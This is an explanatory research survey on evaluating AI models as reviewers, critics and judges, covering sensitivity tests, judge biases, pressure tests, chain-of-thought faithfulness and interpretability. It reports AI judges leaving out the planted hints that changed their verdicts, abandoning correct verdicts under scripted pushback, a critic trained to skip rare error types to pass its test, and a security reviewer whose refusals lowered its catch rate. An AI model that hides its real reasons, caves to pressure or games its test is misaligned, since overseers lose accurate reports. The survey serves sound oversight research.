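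In 2024 the opposite gap attracted attention. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes experiments in which GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about AI-generated text. Language models are therefore not reliably better at either writing or judging, so an examiner has to test whichever one the job needs. A study reviewer has to do more than judge, because to approve the pregnancy study it must think of every alternative explanation that might undermine the conclusion, which is closer to writing the list.

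### When a famous answer gets in the way

In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three, and in those cases the car is behind the remaining door. If the host has instead forgotten where the car is, opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal a goat, switching wins only half the time. The two versions are worded almost identically, but the answer depends on whether the host knows where the car is.

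Altered puzzles like this are sensitivity tests, since a model that recognises the famous puzzle can give the famous answer without using the rest of the text. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, discuss a "Dumb Monty Hall problem" devised by Colin Fraser, which ChatGPT failed in 2023 and language models were solving about a year later. They argue that the models improved because people had written about the new puzzle or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning. Collins and Thorne then gave another version to a panel of models and a panel of people, and the two panels' answers were starkly different. They expect models to solve that version eventually too, for the same reasons.

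They also describe "overshadowing", in which so much writing agrees on the answer to a question that models miss small changes to the question that make that answer absurd. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that prior associations can make models fail even when they encode the information they need.

The new puzzle is good evidence of overshadowing in the models Collins and Thorne tested. Their explanation of why models improve is weaker. Once people have discussed a puzzle online, a model could solve it because of better reasoning or better coverage, so its success doesn't favour Collins and Thorne or their opponents. The open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 count against Collins and Thorne's broader conclusion that the intelligence is in the humans and not the models.

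An editor should worry about overshadowing wherever critics have a standard objection. Hundreds of articles explain why observational studies of vitamin pills mislead, so a reviewer could easily raise that objection even to the study in which a health service assigned the pills by lottery.

Familiar content can also affect judgments about whether an argument is valid, which shouldn't depend on content. From "all apples are edible fruits" and "all edible fruits are fruits", it follows that all apples are fruits. From "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions", it follows that some apples are institutions (given that there are apples). Both arguments are valid, but in experiments that Queloz and Beckmann describe, a language model was less likely to accept the second. This is a failure of invariance, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend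 on whether the premises are true.

They describe a plainer failure in GPT-2, an early language model that other researchers had trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It did this reliably, but certain actors' names were associated with good or bad reviews in the training data, and replacing one actor's name with another's often reversed the model's classification. GPT-2 is small and very old, so this is weak evidence about the models a journal could buy today, but it is a real counterpart of the imaginary label reviewer.

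### Removing the phrase that matters

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) reports one of the largest recent sensitivity tests. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each, either by deleting a phrase or by replacing key words with similar but wrong ones. They then gave all the true and false definitions to six model configurations and asked whether each definition was correct.

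Most of the models rejected about nine in ten false definitions or more, but they also rejected most of the true ones. The researchers had expected the reverse. They thought the models would be nearly perfect on the true definitions, which were probably in their training text, and would struggle with the false ones.

| Model | Accepted true definitions | Accepted false definitions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
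| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 37.0% | 37.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 5.6% | 32.2 points |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 3.9% | 29.3 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 10.4% | 22.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 7.9% | 14.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 3.8% | 12.5 points |

The difference in the last column is the best measure of sensitivity here. A model whose verdict never changed when the definition did would score zero, and a perfect judge would score 100. Testing the models only on false definitions would have been misleading. GPT-5.2 without reasoning caught the most, at 96.2%, but was the least sensitive of the six models, while Opus 4.6 caught the fewest and was the most sensitive.

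Deleting a phrase doesn't always make a definition false, so some of the low scores may come from errors in the answer key. One edited definition describes a "conversational" system as one where the interaction resembles a human dialogue, but omits that the interaction is between user and system. Many experts would accept that definition. Ejaz and colleagues also judged that in 62% of the wrong rejections they sampled from GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the criticism was accurate but the standard was too strict. The other models' wrong rejections, however, mostly cited faults that didn't exist.

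The models were worse at spotting omissions than substitutions. Of the 69 false definitions that all six accepted, 62 had a phrase missing. Sometimes a model filled the gap from its own knowledge. For example, "demand paging" means moving pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs them. Ejaz and colleagues deleted "to main storage", and Opus 4.6 accepted the shortened definition while explaining that the pages go into main memory.

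The flaw in the vitamin D study is an omission of this kind, since the investigators never measured smoking or exercise. A reviewer that has read thousands of careful studies might assume they did, because such studies usually do. An examiner could test for this by deleting from a sound study the one sentence that says what the investigators adjusted for.

Results in law show the same trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well 14 model configurations judge whether citations in legal briefs support the points they are attached to. The models caught 93% to 100% of the easy bad citations, but only 51.5% to 82.7% of the hard ones. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, five of which are bad in ways that are hard to catch. At the rates in these tests, GPT-4o would catch about four of the five but wrongly flag about 48 good citations. Claude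 Opus 4.6 would catch two or three and wrongly flag about five. Gemini 3.1 Pro would catch about four and wrongly flag about 11.

Reasoning raised the share of hard bad citations that GPT-5.4 caught from 64% to 82%, with almost no change in false alarms. If more time to reason makes models this much better at telling bad citations from good ones, tests that switch reasoning off will underrate the systems that journals and law firms use.

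### Who writes the answers to what-if questions

A what-if question needs a known correct answer to be scored against, and people who write that answer by intuition may get it wrong. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models' behaviour, avoids this problem by starting from a known causal model. The researchers can intervene on one factor in that model and trace the effects through to the text.

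Suppose a volunteer's record says that she doesn't smoke, runs twice a week and has good lung function, and someone asks how it would read if she had smoked for 20 years. The smallest edit would only change "non-smoker" to "smoker". But if smoking damages the lungs, her lung function should change too, and if breathlessness would have put her off running, her exercise should also change. Her age should stay the same, because smoking doesn't affect it.

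Like people, language models tend to make the smallest edit. Explanations based on model-written edits therefore did surprisingly well on an older benchmark whose reference answers came from human annotators, but failed on *LIBERTy*. The older scores measured how well models imitate human editing, so they don't support the claim that the models grasped what depends on what. This casts doubt on the test more than on the dependence account itself. The same problem can arise when a language model writes the altered studies for an examination, since it may change the sentence about smoking and leave the rest of the paper as it was.

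### Moral judgments and their reasons

When people disagree about a moral question, an examiner who scores only verdicts will mostly measure agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Changing the deciding fact partly avoids this problem. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. In a second version, the label was right and she didn't read it. People who disagree about how severely to treat mistakes can still agree that she deserves more blame in the second version. The examiner can therefore check whether a model blames her more in that version, without first deciding how much blame she deserves.

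A fair judgment of the nurse depends on what she knew. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models that recognise a person's state of mind also use it to predict and judge what the person does. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the state of mind in 99.4% of cases but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. Such a model might say that the nurse had no way of knowing about the label and then call her careless. The gap on that benchmark ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points across models. On a second benchmark it was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying than at recognising. Prompting closed part of the gap, which supports Queloz and Beckmann's view that a model can have an ability and still fail to show it.

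Those scores pool predictions with judgments, so they don't measure moral competence alone. A better test would mark the verdict and the reason separately, as Ejaz and colleagues did for definitions when they sorted answers into four groups by whether the verdict and the reasoning were each right. Dishaw's journalist Anna, who weighs all the right considerations but wrongly decides to lie to her family, belongs in the group with good reasoning and a wrong verdict. Some of Opus 4.6's answers belong there too. In 62% of the sampled cases where it accepted a false definition, it had already identified the flaw. A stricter instruction about when to reject a definition might have fixed those answers.

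## Behavioural evidence: AI systems as critics and judges

A model that is poor at judging definitions might still be a good critic if developers train it for the task. OpenAI tried this in 2024 because it expected that even experienced people would soon be unable to check its models' answers reliably. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code.

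Contractors produced training material by adding subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, then describing each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs wouldn't be too easy to find. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques like the ones they ranked highly. Since the contractors knew of at least one real bug, they were less likely to favour a critique that merely sounded thorough.

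CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into code than experienced contractors who spent about fifty minutes on each piece. For naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time. But the models also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

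Training also taught CriticGPT to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which helps it pass a test made of inserted bugs but makes it worse at reviewing code. McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers only to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Deciding that work is faulty and finding the fault therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and a journal should test its reviewer on both.

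### What newer critics catch

OpenAI's next code reviewer could read a whole project and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they cared more about avoiding false alarms than about catching every bug, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. On their account, a comment is worth making only if this sum is positive:

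P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes 15 minutes to check, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 15 minutes. If a real bug would waste five hours, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 10% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only half an hour, the chance has to be at least 67%. A journal would need its own figures, since a false alarm could get a sound study rejected.

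Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the comments were good, because people sometimes follow bad advice and ignore good advice. The figure also leaves out the bugs that the reviewer never mentioned, and there can be many of these. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), 78.0% of the comments from one commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems in that test found about a third.

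Results were much better in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which used 1,800 review tasks based on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments for 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the change was merged into the main code, and for 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The second figure matters more for delegated oversight because human reviewers had missed those bugs. If people and AI reviewers tend to miss the same bugs, both figures overstate how well the AI does on bugs that nobody has found yet.

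How well a model reviews also depends on the tools around it, so an editor who reads that a model is good at reviewing should ask which tools it had. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models 265 real changes that had introduced security holes into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the holes. OpenAI's specialised security tool lowered the catch rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it declined to answer, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points.

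An AI system's score at finding errors in scientific papers depends heavily on who chose the errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly everything in the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text instead of changing it. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 of the 100, and the worst caught 30. The 99% detection rate that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott reported for their best model doesn't conflict with this result, but it may reflect the choice of errors as much as the model's ability.

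GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch those 71 errors. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers also had flaws, but Litvak didn't check them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured both how many of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct and how many of the issues listed by human experts they covered, using papers from the Nature family of journals. GPT-5.4's criticisms were correct 93.8% of the time but covered only 26.6% of the experts' issues. Two Claude Opus models covered 38% to 39%, and 71% to 76% of their criticisms were correct. A journal that has someone read every criticism might choose a Claude model, while one that rejects papers automatically would be safer with GPT-5.4.

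When Litvak pooled the answers from every system, the systems had together caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that all measures and exclusions were reported, and no system flagged the omission.

Models had the same trouble with the shortened software definitions, but this weakness may depend partly on the instructions they receive. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models given a general instruction found 31% of the missing premises in flawed chains of reasoning. When the instruction listed the types of error to look for, they found 79%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. An instruction to look only for omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models then also objected to half of the sound chains. Listing the error types thus made the models better at telling flawed chains from sound ones,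 whereas the omissions-only instruction mostly made them more likely to object to any chain.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a critic that is right by accident. A C function copied a network address into text, and the copying step could read past the end of the memory that held the address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly said that the function was vulnerable, but it blamed a different line and praised the faulty copying step as good practice. A programmer who followed this critique would change the wrong line and leave the vulnerability in place.

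Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, and compared each model's explanation with an expert-verified diagnosis. They found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts were based on wrong reasoning. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, so the figure may well be lower for the best models now. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human graders gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations full marks in 93.6% of their evaluations.

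Suppose a journal tests its study reviewer on 100 flawed studies and 100 sound ones. The reviewer correctly flags 80 of the flawed studies but gives the wrong reason for 30% of those 80.

| What the reviewer does | 100 flawed studies | 100 sound studies |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the study for its real flaw | 56 | 0 |
| Flags the study for a wrong reason | 24 | 20 |
| Passes the study | 20 | 80 |

If the journal scores only verdicts, the reviewer is right about 160 of the 200 studies, or 80%. If a flag counts only when the reason is also right, the score falls to 136, or 68%. The difference is larger for an editor who has to tell authors what is wrong with their studies. Of the 100 studies that the reviewer flags, 80 are flawed, but the reviewer correctly identifies the flaw in only 56.

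Some of the 24 lucky flags may be ordinary false alarms. A reviewer that wrongly complains about sample size in a fifth of all studies will sometimes complain about a study that has some other flaw, and a test that scores only verdicts will count this as a success. Conversely, an examiner may mark a good critique as wrong because the reviewer found a real flaw that isn't in the answer key.

Asking the critic to point to the flaw is a stricter test. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 713 pairs, each made up of a paper and an inserted error that undermined one of the paper's main claims. The models had to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, including the right passage 39.1% of the time when it could name ten and 19.2% when it could name three. These models are also more than a year old.

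A reviewer can object to the right passage and still miss the source of the error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may only be where an earlier mistake becomes visible. A reviewer that objects to the last sentence of the vitamin D study has found where the error shows, but softening that sentence would not establish whether the pills work.

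### The right reason for the wrong verdict

Dishaw's hedge fund manager could explain why raising the price of a medicine was wrong but didn't treat this as a reason not to do it. Similarly, *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that AI judges of university-level mathematical proofs often identify a fatal error but still award generous partial credit. The models tended to treat a proof as a collection of statements and reward the true ones, whereas a human marker knows that a proof with a false central step proves nothing.

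*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found the same pattern in a more recent test. In one solution, a student set up the problem wrongly and then applied a correct theorem to the result. The step deserved no marks, because the theorem didn't apply to the faulty set-up. A judge that goes down the marking scheme and adds up points will still award some. Taking the majority view of several attempts doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

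An AI judge's ability to see a flaw can depend on having the answer. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a judge that, given reference material for a hard competition problem, found a serious logical flaw in a proof and gave the proof one point out of seven. Without that material, the judge called the same proof "essentially correct" and gave it all seven. An editor usually turns to an AI judge because there is no reference solution, so a judge's scores on tests that supply one will overestimate how well it works for the editor.

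Judges can disregard their own reasons outside mathematics as well. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges assessed claims for which the evidence was mixed. Their instructions allowed them to say so, but they sometimes ruled for one side. When they had to list the evidence for and against a claim first, most judges had usually listed the evidence against their one-sided verdict in the same exchange. This is a failure of basing, because the list didn't determine the verdict. It also suggests that a reviewer might list every weakness of the pregnancy study and still not conclude that "nobody can tell from these data", even when that is the right verdict.

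### Order, length, names and tone

Early AI judges were easy to sway with features unrelated to quality. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested how far this is still true. They gave models pairs of answers, one known to be better, then edited an irrelevant feature and counted how many verdicts changed. They also sent each original pair twice and subtracted the number of verdicts that changed without any edit. The table gives the remaining changes per 100 verdicts for two models from the first years of AI judging and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

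| What the researchers changed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Said that a famous model wrote the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Said that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Padded the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padded the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Added an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
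| Rewrote one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

The best-known bias, favouring an answer because it comes first or second, has almost disappeared from these models but persists in some others. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

The new judges have instead become strict about presentation. They now penalise padding and citations rather than reward them, even in the better answer. Some of this strictness may be reasonable, since the citations were fake and an answer rewritten in an angry or fearful tone may also be less clear. Penalising padding is harder to justify, because the judges were told to ignore length. The experiment tested only cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones, so it doesn't show whether a confident tone has any effect. An editor should still expect these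 judges to underrate a sound study written in clumsy or wordy prose.

Testing AI reviewers of scientific papers requires both edits that should change the verdict and edits that shouldn't. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes such an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych, who made 391 edits that broke the support for a paper's claims and 540 that did not affect its soundness. The models also responded to irrelevant changes of wording.

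Judges also trust what other people have written about the work too much. The code reviewers in *Lights-off* sometimes believed misleading descriptions of the changes they were reviewing. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave four judges a set of texts and a record of which were up to date. When the record had a gap, the judges missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record might be incomplete, three of the judges caught most of these faults again, but their old false alarms also returned. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without checking one against the other. A study reviewer with this habit might believe a cover letter that says the investigators adjusted for everything relevant.

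### When the author argues back

Authors often dispute a rejection, and a good reviewer should give way only to good arguments. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as deciding whether a message is toxic or whether a machine wrote a text. After each verdict, the researchers replied with a scripted challenge, which could be mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, or a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. They continued for up to ten turns.

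The nine models abandoned 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pressure. When another model wrote the challenges and adapted them to the conversation, the range rose to 62% to 91%. Repeating the question or trivially changing it altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable under trivial changes, at 2%, but abandoned 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. Running a reviewer several times on the same study therefore won't show whether it will keep its verdict when challenged.

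Most of the changes moved the verdict away from the right answer, 56% to 63% of them under scripted pressure and 70% under adaptive pressure. If a judge starts out right 60% of the time and backs down regardless of whether it was right, 60% of its changes will be for the worse. So the scripted results are roughly what one would expect if a judge's willingness to back down has little to do with whether it was right.

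The researchers deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one of their datasets, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, although adaptive pressure worked just as well. They also switched reasoning off for the OpenAI and Claude models and didn't test people, code or proofs. The results therefore don't show that a current reasoning model would drop its objection to the vitamin D study as easily, but an editor who plans to let authors talk to the reviewer should first test whether it would.

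### How sure the judge is

An editor could cope with many of these weaknesses if the reviewer's confidence showed which verdicts to check, but models from 2024 and 2025 were too confident for this. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models on a set of difficult judging tasks and found that their confidence tended to exceed their accuracy.

Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", newer judges that write no text and return a probability for each allowed answer. Their calibration varied a great deal with the material. Clef had an average gap of 2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on questions with definite answers, and 18 points on a mixture of ordinary user requests. Solar Decide reported 90% confidence on average on the user requests but was right 67% of the time. A journal that measured calibration only on the questions with definite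 answers would have trusted both models too much on the user requests.

Low confidence was a useful warning of some biases. For most of the irrelevant features, 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But adding an emotional tone or a fake citation to the better answer overturned even confident verdicts, and the better calibrated models were no less biased. So an editor can't rely on a model's overall calibration to decide how far to trust its verdict on a manuscript with an angry tone.

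Disagreement between judges may be a better warning than anything one judge reports. In the Meta experiments, the size of the majority among the nine models was a better predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure than repeated runs of a single model. If a panel of AI reviewers splits over the pregnancy study, the editor should send it to a specialist. Agreement is less informative, because different models make some of the same mistakes.

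### Planted hints

To test whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer, researchers can ask it a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers then count how often the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

For the study reviewer, the hint could be a note in the journal's files that an earlier referee recommended rejection. Suppose the reviewer passes a sound study without the note but flags it with the note. If the reviewer then criticises only the study's failure to measure exercise, it has left out the note that changed its verdict.

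Reasoning models write a long working text before their answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the models often acknowledged a hint in this working text but left it out of the answer. This matters because an editor will normally read only the answer. The exact rates are uncertain. One automated scoring method found that the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, while another method, applied to the same experiment, gave 82.6%. For hints that flattered the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. An earlier experiment found a rate of only 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but it used different questions, hints and scoring, so the difference may not reflect progress.

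*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible in some cases. The referee's note might make the reviewer look again at the methods section and find a real problem there. The critique would then omit the note but still give the reason for the verdict. An examiner can check whether the verdict depended on the problem or the note by fixing the problem and leaving the note in place. If the reviewer now passes the study, the verdict depended on the problem.

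### Predicting a judge from its explanations

In the basing test from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a person predicts a model's answers from its explanation. But a good predictor will often guess correctly without the explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a fairer version. The predictor, which may be a person or another model, guesses the model's answer to an altered question first without the explanation and then with it. If 70 of 100 guesses are right without the explanation and 80 are right with it, the explanation raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

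*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers do help predict how they will answer altered versions of a question, but help less the further the altered question is from the original. So the reviewer's critique of the vitamin D study may be a fair guide to how it would judge that study if the investigators had measured smoking, but a poor guide to how it will judge the pregnancy study.

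The results were worse for unusual behaviour and mistakes, which is where an overseer most needs an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models gave predictors no advantage. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they now included specific claims about the models' behaviour that were often wrong. Training a reviewer to sound forthcoming could therefore mislead an editor who already has a fair idea of how it behaves.

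### Human experts misreport their reasons too

A defender of AI reviewers can reply that people also wrongly explain their own decisions. A referee who rejects a paper because he dislikes research on supplements may sincerely believe that he rejected it for its sample size. People still rely on experts despite this. Patients would be right to trust a surgeon whose operations nearly always succeed, even if she described her technique badly.

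The surgeon's patients can rely on her results because other people can see them. When nobody can check an overseer's verdicts, we have to rely much more on the reasons it gives. This is most serious for approvals, because an editor can't confirm an approval as easily as a reported flaw. If the reviewer decided to approve the pregnancy study first and wrote its list of ruled-out explanations afterwards, the list is weak evidence that it looked for problems at all.

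One referee's hidden prejudice affects only the few papers that referee sees, and other referees have other prejudices. A single model could rely on the same hidden cue in judging every paper a journal receives, and authors who discovered the cue could write their papers to suit it. However, an editor can test a model in a way no referee would tolerate, by submitting the same study a hundred times, with and without the suspected cue. The model reviews each copy without remembering the others.

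## Evidence from inside the models

When an editor resubmits a study with and without a suspected cue, the test covers only that cue. Researchers with access to the model's internal numbers can instead examine the calculation that turns the manuscript into a verdict, which is called mechanistic interpretability. In principle, this could distinguish a reviewer that detects the flaw from one that follows a cue nobody has thought of. A journal that rents its AI reviewer would need the developer's help to get this access.

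### Present, used or needed

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer changes the activations using weights learned during training. The activations in the last layer determine which word is likely to come next.

A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to detect information in a model's activations. To look for confounding, they would give the model many studies, label each one as confounded or not, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations in one layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights for those activations, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means "confounded". If the probe also works on new studies, the information is present in that layer.

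A probe can detect a different feature from the one it was meant to find. Beckmann and Queloz point out that examples of politicians are also examples of people, so a probe for politicians needs carefully chosen negative examples. If every confounded study in the training set were observational and every other study randomised, a probe for confounding might only detect whether a study is observational. Even a probe that detects the right feature doesn't show that the model uses that information.

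In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and observe the output to test whether the model uses a particular representation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one on its model Claude. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

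Some interventions are too strong to show how a model normally works. Beckmann and Queloz recount an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers set the representation's activation to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The representation can evidently change the model's output, but ordinary text would never activate it that strongly.

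Ablation means switching a part of the model off. If the model then fails at a task, it needed that part. If it still succeeds, the part may have been idle, or another part may have taken over its role. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) mentions evidence that language models can repair their own computations after an intervention.

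A circuit is a group of parts that carry out a calculation together. Beckmann and Queloz describe a simple circuit that completes repeated phrases. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and "Michael" appears again later. One part of the circuit has already marked each word with the word before it. A second part finds the word that followed "Michael" last time and copies it. This works just as well for a random string of words, so the model doesn't need to have memorised the name. Finding a circuit shows researchers how a model gets its answer, which neither a probe nor an ablation does alone.

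### A board the model never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can change many squares. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without the rules or a view of the board, and had to predict a legal next move.

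After the model was trained on 20 million random games, its top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any of the games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The copy's top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it couldn't have been reciting games.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% or so for a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network. This gap makes it less likely that the non-linear probes were computing the board themselves.

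Linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. When Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. To recover its colour, a probe would have to map "mine" to black on one turn and to white on the next, and no weighted sum of the disc's label and whose turn it is can do that. So when a probe fails, the information may still be in the model in a form the researchers didn't expect.

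Both groups also changed the model's activations so that one disc on its internal board switched sides, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Without the edit, the predictions contained about 2.7 errors on average, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12 for Li and colleagues, and to 0.10 for Nanda and colleagues, who just added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The edits worked even when they produced a board that no legal game could reach.

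This is strong evidence for the kind of understanding that the dependence account describes. When the researchers changed the model's internal board, its predicted moves changed to match. Other models learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

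The evidence is less clear late in the game. From about the thirtieth move, the model increasingly often had the correct legal moves before the layer where the probes could first read the whole board. The probes also became less accurate towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have simpler ways to find legal moves by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal.

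Beckmann and Queloz infer from this that models will drop an accurate picture of the world when a shortcut is available. But when Nanda and colleagues edited boards after move 30, the edits still worked, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them. The model seems to use the board and the shortcuts together. A study reviewer might behave similarly with a type of study that is nearly always flawed, because a quick rule would usually give the right verdict. An examiner should look for the rare sound study of that type.

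### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports how researchers worked out the method a small network learned from examples of such sums. There are only 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers held some back for testing.

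According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network at first memorised the training sums, so it soon got all of them right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. It happened only when training also penalised large weights, which favours compact methods over long lists of stored answers.

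Ablation showed that the circuit that generalised had formed gradually before the jump, while the test scores still looked poor. At various points in training, the researchers removed the circuit to see how well the memorised answers worked alone, then removed everything else to see how well the circuit worked alone. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that interference from the memorised answers hid the circuit until the penalty on large weights removed those answers. An examiner who saw only the early test scores would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned nothing general.

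The finished circuit treats each number as a rotation. A full turn is 113 steps, so 55 becomes an angle of about 175.2° and 71 becomes about 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn returns to the same point on the circle.

The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines two angles *A* and *B* with formulas from school trigonometry:

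cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

It then scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. The right answer, 13, gets the maximum score of 1, but 12 and 14 both get 0.998, which is close enough to risk a wrong answer.

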